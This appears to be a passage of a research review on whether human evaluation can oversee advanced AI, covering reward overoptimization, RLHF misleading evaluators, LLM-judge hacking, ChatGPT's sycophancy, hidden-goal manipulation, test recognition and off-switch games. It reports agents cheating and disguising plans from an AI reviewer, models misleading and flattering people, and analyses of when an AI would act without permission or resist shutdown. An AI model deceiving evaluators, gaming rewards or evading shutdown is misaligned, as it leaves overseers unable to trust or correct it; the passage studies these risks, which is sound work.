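$$\frac{\text{good accepted}}{\text{bad accepted}} = \frac{\text{good submitted}}{\text{bad submitted}} \times \frac{\text{share of good accepted}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

The odds that a proposal is good start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Passing the review multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, to give 18 to 99. Passing a second review multiplies them by 18 again if the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, so about 77% of the proposals that pass both reviews are good. The second review doesn't change the odds if both reviewers make exactly the same errors.

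| Review | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Share of accepted that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Two reviewers, identical errors | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| One reviewer, false positive rate of 50% | 9 | 495 | 1.8% |

The last row shows what could happen if an AI optimised its proposals to pass the review. The reviewer still accepts 90% of the good proposals but now also accepts half of the bad ones, and fewer than one in fifty accepted proposals is good.

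Two reviewers who read the same textbooks may miss the same flaw, and two copies of one language model are even more likely to. The number of reviewers therefore matters less than how much their mistakes differ. Rejecting some good proposals does little harm if an AI can easily write more, so a reviewer can be very strict, provided that the strictness keeps out bad work. For at least half of the accepted proposals to be good, this reviewer would have to accept fewer than one in a hundred of the bad ones.

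Strictness alone may not achieve that. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares language models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama-3.3-70B accepted all of the proposals that the experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. If it reviewed the thousand proposals above with the first prompt, about 1% of those it accepted would be good, which is hardly better than choosing at random. With the second prompt, the share would still be under 2%. Llama-3.3-70B is old, and newer models may do better.

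The result also depends on who writes the proposals. If half of them were good, the same reviewer would be right about 95% of the time. Some critics think an AI that seeks approval would do far worse than ten in a thousand, because many more documents look like good proposals than are good ones. One critic imagined $2^{200}$ promising documents, of which only $2^{100}$ describe something that works. A system that picked a promising document at random would almost never pick one that works.

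A defender of delegation replied that the same count of possible documents would seem to rule out good proposals by human authors, who do sometimes write them. People usually try to work out what is true rather than choose at random from everything that sounds convincing, and the count doesn't show whether an AI would do the same. The defender also thought that the length of the review matters. Fooling a reviewer who has ten minutes may be easier than doing good work, but if well-informed critics have months to look for flaws, doing good work may soon become easier.

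### Can people delegate alignment research?

The dispute matters in practice because some researchers hope AI will do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike thinks human researchers may not solve the remaining problems in time, and he would like to train AI to help. People would keep control by evaluating the research, which he believes is easier than doing it.

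Leike argues that good alignment ideas are easier to evaluate than to invent, because otherwise a person who had one could not convince anyone else. Everybody would have to invent the same idea separately, which seems strange. One reply is that human scientists can trust one another's work partly because its errors are usually honest, whereas an AI trained to win approval might search for the proposal that looks best while hiding a flaw. Leike also raises this worry and calls it one of the core difficulties.

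*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how delegating alignment research to AI agents could fail even if none of them tried to sabotage the work. The research could contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the agents noticed. Developers would then believe that the next system was safe when it wasn't. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can decide not to go ahead.

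How likely this is depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by the tools available for evaluating it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people try to improve a measured score. In normal science, they run experiments and interpret the results, as biologists do. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and the work looks more like philosophy or futurism. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't belong in this category because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

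Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that resembles other sciences. People have a decent record of evaluating those sciences, and companies that want to automate them will have to solve many of the same problems. He is more worried about conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

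One critic replied that normal science is full of conceptual problems too. The critic had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and others nearer 10. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same figures. The critic thinks one experiment measured something slightly different from what the researchers assumed. A person can usually confirm such a mistake once an AI points it out, but can't easily confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing, just as nobody can easily confirm that a program has no bugs.

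### Research with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on work of the first kind. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

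The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers measured each failure with three to five of these benchmarks and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. If the score on any one benchmark didn't improve, the total was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well only on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

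The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and hadn't only learned to pass particular tests. When the agents had just one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise in this way.

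For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

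People were still essential to this research because they chose the benchmarks, but they did not have to judge each of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed. The agents cheated in 2.4% of cases, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

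In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So with a good enough test, a weaker system can help align a stronger one.

The method depends on someone knowing which failure to measure. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also worry about failures that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Experiments on these failures would take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

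### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

Much of research is deciding what to try before there is any score to go by. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and models make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Four experienced researchers rated each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

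Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, the figure rose to 68% for judgements they were highly confident in. The comparison was with people outside the discussion, so the improvement can't simply be due to two people persuading each other. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements where the two proposals' ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%.

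If experts agree on about three-quarters of the clearest cases, one expert's approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good. Agreement doesn't show that the experts are right either, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. People may do better with more time, as one reader calculated that each proposal had received only about ten minutes of attention.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The models did not get to discuss their answers, and in the comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. With so few pairs of proposals, each model's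 score could be off by about ten points, so the results don't show which models judge proposals best.

AI agents did better relative to human researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues, which gave the agents a score after every attempt. If this difference lasts, AI will speed up research with measurable results much more than other research. Companies can measure whether a new model is more capable, and eventually whether it earns more money, but making it safe depends partly on judgements that experts struggle to agree on. Such an imbalance would support Nielsen's worry that a shortage of human judgement slows safeguards more than discoveries.

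## Does training on human approval reward good work or convincing work?

An evaluator who makes mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are random and nobody exploits them, but training exploits them by reinforcing whatever scored well. A wrong answer that fools the evaluator scores as high as a right one, so training on approval rewards convincing work as well as good work.

### Ratings that contain errors

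*When is Goodhart catastrophic* treats a human rating, $U$, as the sum of the work's true quality, $V$, and the evaluator's error, $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

An answer can get a high rating because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or both. Keeping only the highest-rated answers therefore selects for overrating as well as quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split for a simple case. If quality and error both follow bell curves, average zero and have nothing to do with each other, then an answer rated $u$ has an expected quality of

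$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

If quality and rating error have equal variance, an answer rated 6 points above average is about 3 points better than average. If the error has four times the variance of quality, the answer is only 1.2 points better. The ratings overstate the difference, but a higher rating still means better work, so further optimisation still helps.

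This stops being true when a few errors are very large. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the evaluator rates every answer perfectly except for one in a thousand, which contains a trick that adds ten points to its rating. The highest-rated of 10 answers will almost never contain the trick, and will be about 1.5 points better than average. The highest-rated of 100 will be about 2.3 points better than average. Among 10,000 answers, about ten will contain the trick and be rated above all the others. The highest-rated answer will then be the best of those ten, so it will be no better than the one chosen from 10 answers. If some tricks were also much stronger than others, choosing from more answers would mostly select stronger tricks, and quality would fall back towards the average.

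Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Wealth, unlike height, is heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors in the ratings are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, selecting for ever higher ratings eventually gives work of only average quality. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the same selection raises quality without limit. Scores from the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but they warn that future rewards may be different.

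The weakest part of this model is its assumption that errors are independent of quality. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that a smart expert usually forms a sound opinion of an alignment proposal, but that this would no longer hold if the proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The evaluator's errors would then grow with the ability of the system being evaluated, unlike random noise.

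Even an evaluator who never misjudges excellent work may not be good enough. In a counterexample from the same discussion, an evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad work but erratic about mediocre work. If the errors are large enough, the highest ratings go to overrated mediocre work, because such errors are more common than work that deserves those ratings.

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because the theorem shows only that optimisation achieves nothing, which leaves people where they started. The reply was that the starting point could itself be a disaster if a superintelligence were capable of drastic actions and training on ratings had done nothing to steer it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a case in which further optimisation makes the true result steadily worse.

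*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much information people can supply. Unless they specify the goal in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable system that maximises the resulting score will cause a catastrophe, whereas a less capable system could do useful work with the same score. The scarcity of human judgement therefore makes high capability dangerous, which is a problem for the argument from training because it treats that scarcity as a safeguard. However, the result applies only to a system that actually maximises its score, and a system trained on a score may not end up with that goal.

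### Optimising until the score misleads

Gao and colleagues measured how the problem develops as optimisation gets stronger. Paying people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones.

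The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. When the researchers optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the language model would normally give, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the improvement has gone. Bell-curve errors would have slowed the improvement without reversing it, so the reversal shows that some of the errors were of a more harmful kind.

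Larger reward models gave better results, and so did more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since fitted a law that accounts for the amount of preference data, again with a large model in place of the human. More human judgement can therefore allow more optimisation before the score becomes misleading. But a developer who has only the imperfect score can't tell when actual quality has peaked, because the score keeps rising.

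### How RLHF misled its evaluators

These experiments did not show whether real people would be fooled, because a reward model might give high marks to nonsense that any person would reject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people directly, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them. Evaluators earned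 more money for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human verdicts to train one for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, after noticing that the evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

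| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, which is worse than chance. The false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, and a rise in that rate made the review of a thousand research proposals almost worthless in the earlier example.

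The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, but these programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. One of these programs passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three that its evaluator wrote. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.1%, but it was clear enough for the evaluator to spot the flaw. In the reading task, the models trained with RLHF invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

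To test whether the reward caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. On the programming task, people's confidence also became a better guide to whether the program worked. So reinforcement learning did not inevitably make the models misleading, and the imperfect reward caused most of the problem.

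The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time and no AI help. Experts given a week might have caught many of the errors. But a company that trains on millions of ratings will get most of them from people in a hurry, and its own spot checks may not reveal the problem if the answers fool its staff too.

### The wrong sum that a judge accepted

Later experiments found the same pattern with a language model as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school arithmetic problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The judges did not learn during the experiment.

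In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the solution.

A tired teacher might make the same mistake, because the method is right, the layout is familiar, and only the last line is wrong. Nothing in the solution suggests a clever attack. Training against the judge did not favor 41 over 31, because the judge approved both.

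Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 for which the judge's verdicts were recorded, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in most cases it fell. For the smaller model, the three judges from the Qwen2.5 family gave these results after 150 training steps:

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
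|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Within each family of models, the training fooled the larger judge less. But judges of similar size from different families varied widely, so size alone doesn't make a judge reliable. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the accuracy of the larger trained model rose by about 5 points. The smaller one made no clear progress even then, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

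Wang planned two comparisons to test whether a judge is safe from being fooled when it is much more capable than the system it judges. In both, the judge with the bigger lead was fooled sooner. The quality of the judge may matter more than its lead, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two. Wang ran each combination only two to four times, on one kind of problem, with judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. No judge was clearly weaker than the model it judged, as people supervising a superintelligence normally would be. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did use a weaker judge, and the stronger model learned to exploit it, though less so when it trained in debates.

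### Solving the problem before reading the answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a remedy that would probably have caught the wrong sum. The problem appeared when Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to similar arithmetic problems, with little opportunity to reason step by step. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. Requiring judges from three different model families to agree did not solve the problem, as they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

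Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess cut the false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that had already added up Randy's, Peter's and Quincy's pictures would have had its own total of 41 to compare with the given answer of 31.

The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. If it accepts only answers that match its own, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

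$$\text{false positive rate} \leq 1 - \text{judge's accuracy}$$

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the other system got wrong. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of these, which limited the false positive rate to 7%. A judge who could solve only 20% would have a limit of 80%, which is hardly a safeguard, and would also reject most of the correct answers. So the remedy works well while evaluators can do the task themselves, and offers much less once the system surpasses them. It also needs answers that can be compared exactly, as numbers can and essays can't.

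A judge can wrongly approve only wrong answers, so if a system is right 90% of the time, the approval rate can exceed the true success rate by at most 10 points. In another of Zhou's results, a model allowed to reason step by step got about 84% of the problems right, and the gap was only 8.6 points. A highly capable system may therefore have little to gain from fooling its judge on most tasks. The risk is greatest on tasks where it often fails, and a few approved failures could matter a great deal if one was a safety test or a plan for a laboratory.

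Rewarding correct answers has its own weakness, because a model can reach them through shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge based on experts' labels to examine how leading models solved hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from shortcuts such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fitted. This may be fine for a user who only wants the answer, but it is a problem for an evaluator who takes the score as evidence that the model can reason through a new case.

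### When ChatGPT became a flatterer

The best-known case outside the laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway.

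Human ratings helped cause the problem, but people also noticed it. Someone who enjoys a compliment in one conversation may be less impressed after seeing the model praise everything, or after reading what it told somebody else. So the need for human approval after release quickly limited the harm here. But any user could recognise this error. The false statistics and unreadable programs in the study by Wen and colleagues would not have provoked the same reaction, because the evaluators who approved them thought they were correct.

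### How easily can AI steer people's decisions?

An AI could also talk people into approving of its work. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people use an AI to help them make decisions, such as which candidate to hire or where to invest. In some conversations, the researchers had told the AI to pursue a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. People made the decision that served this goal 65.4% of the time, although some might have done so anyway. When a second, less capable model monitored the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%. The warnings also made people somewhat less likely to follow good advice from honest assistants.

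In one scenario, the AI was a coding assistant with a hidden goal of getting permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. The argument from approval depends on people refusing such requests when they have no good reason to grant them. Many of these users did not refuse, though this was an experiment and their own files were not at risk.

### Flattery and deception

An AI can win approval for bad work without intending to deceive. In learned flattery, training has strengthened habits that evaluators like, such as sounding confident or agreeing with them, and the AI may not represent the work as bad. In deliberate deception, the AI does represent the work as bad and acts to keep the evaluator from finding out.

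The training experiments show models learning whatever pleases the judge. Wang's models were tiny by current standards, and their errors were ordinary wrong solutions. Wen and colleagues did not tell their models to mislead anyone. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. There may have been nothing like deliberate deception inside the RLHF model, or the detector may have learned to recognise only the artificial case, so the result can't rule deception out.

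Wachowiak and colleagues studied deliberate manipulation, but they had instructed the model to manipulate people. Their results show that a model can steer people when given a reason to, but not whether ordinary training would give it one. The alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of concealment that nobody asked for, because some agents disguised a forbidden plan from an AI reviewer. These cases were rare, and the agents were trying to get a higher score on one task rather than to escape control.

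Occasional careful checks will expose a model that has learned to flatter, because it makes the same kinds of mistake whether or not anyone has the correct answers. Researchers caught the problem this way in all the training experiments. A deceptive system, however, could evade these checks by behaving well whenever it expected one and badly at other times.

### What a passed test is worth

That possibility has become more pressing because models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Based on pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening.

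Recognising a test is not deception, and a model that does so might behave the same way outside the test. But passing is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. Suppose that before the test, people think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and 99% of safe models pass. If only 10% of unsafe models pass, passing raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to about 91%. If unsafe models can recognise the test and 90% of them pass, the chance rises only to about 52%.

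Nobody knows the real percentages, and a more realistic test could bring the second case closer to the first. A failed test is informative in either case, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects it is being watched has given people a clear reason not to release it. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where they do real work. That monitoring often relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so the AI Security Institute's warning applies to it too.

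## Would a highly capable system have reason to accept human verdicts?

The argument from values is strongest when applied to people's tastes. People can be wrong about whether a program works, because that doesn't depend on what they think, but it is harder to see how they could be wrong about what they like. If a diner says she doesn't enjoy the soup, nobody can overrule her. However capable an AI became, it could never judge people's tastes better than they do.

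### Who knows best what people want?

The paper version of *Human-AI Complementarity* describes human preferences as a "slice" of the data where humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)". This is one of its reasons for keeping people involved even if AI becomes the better judge of most other things. Human values also change, and the paper says AI is unlikely to be able to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

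In the forum discussion, Bridgers narrowed the claim. She accepted that people can misjudge their own values, for example when they are short of time. But she argued that a value is a human value only if humans hold it, and that an action no human would endorse even under the best conditions cannot be in line with human values. She conceded that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word, and said it would be better to call humans the source of information about their values.

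Her critic agreed, but a source of information is not necessarily an authority. An AI could still predict people's verdict instead of asking for it, and the critic thought this might be safer because it would leave human control less exposed to manipulation. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking them as their values changed. That gives developers a good reason to keep consulting people, but it doesn't give a system that already treats its predictions as accurate any reason to wait for an answer.

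A better reply to the critic is that people often want to make a decision themselves, even when others can predict it. A perfectly accurate opinion poll would not replace an election, because voters care about who decides as well as who wins. A system that cared about everything people value would therefore have some reason to ask them even when it knew what they would say.

This reply works only if the system cares about what people value. A system could know what people value without being motivated by it, just as a burglar may know which ring the owner would miss most and take it for that reason. The claim that humans are the source of their own values concerns only what a system would need to know.

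People's verdicts can also differ from their values. A system receives a verdict as a click, a word or a number from someone who may have been tired, misinformed or swayed by flattery, which models can learn from ratings. A student who wants good marks accepts that the teacher decides them, but might still change the gradebook. Similarly, a system that aimed for high recorded verdicts would have a reason to influence the people who give them or to change the record.

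### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a system that wanted what was best for people would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The last option is deference, which means leaving a decision to a human when the system could act on its own estimate.

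For example, suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth 6, because the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 4$$

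which is still better than acting. The robot has no instinct to obey. It defers because the person's decision contains information that it lacks.

A more confident robot has less to learn. If it is 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring to the same person is worth only 7.5, so it acts without permission.

| Chance that the action is good | Act now | Switch off | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is wrong 20% of the time |
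|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

With these payoffs there is a simple rule for when deference ends. If $p$ is the chance that the action is good and $e$ is the person's error rate, acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p - e)$. Deferring is therefore better than acting only when

$$e < 1 - p$$

In words, the person has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted on its own. As a system gets better at predicting what people want, $p$ will more often be close to 0 or 1. Its evaluators would have to become more reliable to keep their influence, but the work they judge is becoming harder.

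Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. They did not expect real people to meet this standard. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might similarly consider adults too irrational to defer to.

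Higher stakes can restore a robot's incentive to ask a person. If a bad action had a payoff of -100 instead of -10, a robot that was 95% confident would have an expected payoff of 4.5 from acting and 6.6 from deferring. This is encouraging, since people most need a veto over actions that could be disastrous. But the robot has to recognise that the disaster is possible and count it as seriously as people do. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error, they assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but a person approving a plan too complicated to understand may make mistakes when a great deal is at stake.

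Developers could try to make the system less confident, but this can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between a robot that is too sure of itself, which has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, and one that is too unsure, which keeps waiting and gets little done. Uncertainty is still worth preserving, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without it will not leave its off switch alone when the human is less than fully rational.

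### How little doubt it takes

An error rate much lower than 20% can be enough to end deference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, because it prevents the one booking in ten that she would regret.

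Asking therefore gains only half a point, so Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. She might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Neth shows that any error rate above zero can make asking the worse choice if Rob is confident enough.

The example also shows that learning from a person's answer is different from deferring to it. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, Rob is willing to hear it, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. A developer who watched Rob consult Alice might think she was in control, and would find out otherwise only when she said no and Rob booked it anyway.

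Ignoring Alice is reasonable if Rob has good grounds for his confidence. But if he started with strange beliefs about what she likes, he may be confidently wrong, and her refusal won't correct him. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer when it got people's preferences wrong, so developers would not need to specify those preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that developers would instead need to give the robot the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

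Neth's other objection is that an AI might not always value information. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises average value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it, and no realistic computer can always revise its beliefs perfectly. None of this means that a system would usually refuse to defer, but Neth points out that a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action were irreversible.

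### What happens when it has learned enough?

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn what people want only by letting them decide, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then choose for itself. In the first numerical example, the expected value for a robot that could find out for certain whether the action was good would be 6, compared with 4 if it deferred to the person who is wrong 20% of the time.

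Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right but believes that people know. When it starts to pursue the first goal, people move to switch it off, and it concludes that the first goal was wrong. Shutting down might now look better than dividing its effort between the other two, since people will pursue whichever is right. But it could instead resist the shutdown, study people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. If it expects to be able to do this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

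One defender of the approach replied that resisting shutdown might not be a problem, since it would be good for people if the AI really would learn what they value and act on it. According to Arbital, a system certain to reach the right values would hardly need an off switch, but probably no one knows how to build such a system. If the AI's starting assumptions exclude the right answer, more evidence will only make it more confident in a wrong one.

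Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Its uncertainty about human preferences gives it a reason to consult people. But if it is uncertain only about the colour, their answers will never persuade it that they don't want the paperclips. People most need an off switch when a system's starting assumptions are wrong, and uncertainty within those assumptions doesn't prevent the system from disabling the switch.

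The approach might still be useful while a system has much left to learn about human preferences, because the system then has more to gain from asking. Developers could use that period to improve their methods. This safeguard is weaker than the argument from values implies, because it stops working as the system learns.

### When the system knows something people don't

Even a system with exactly the right goal might have reason to act without permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the person is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the AI, but each knows something the other doesn't.

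In one case, an AI assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping is worth 0. Running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

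If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code. Old code can't do much harm, so asking about it wastes a chance to run it. The person also knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern.

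If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. A superintelligence might know far more than it could explain in the time available, so it would have a reason to act without asking even if its intentions were good. Giving the person more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In another example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant always waits when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes acts alone when the person knows the full number. The outcome is better in the second case, although the person approves fewer of the actions.

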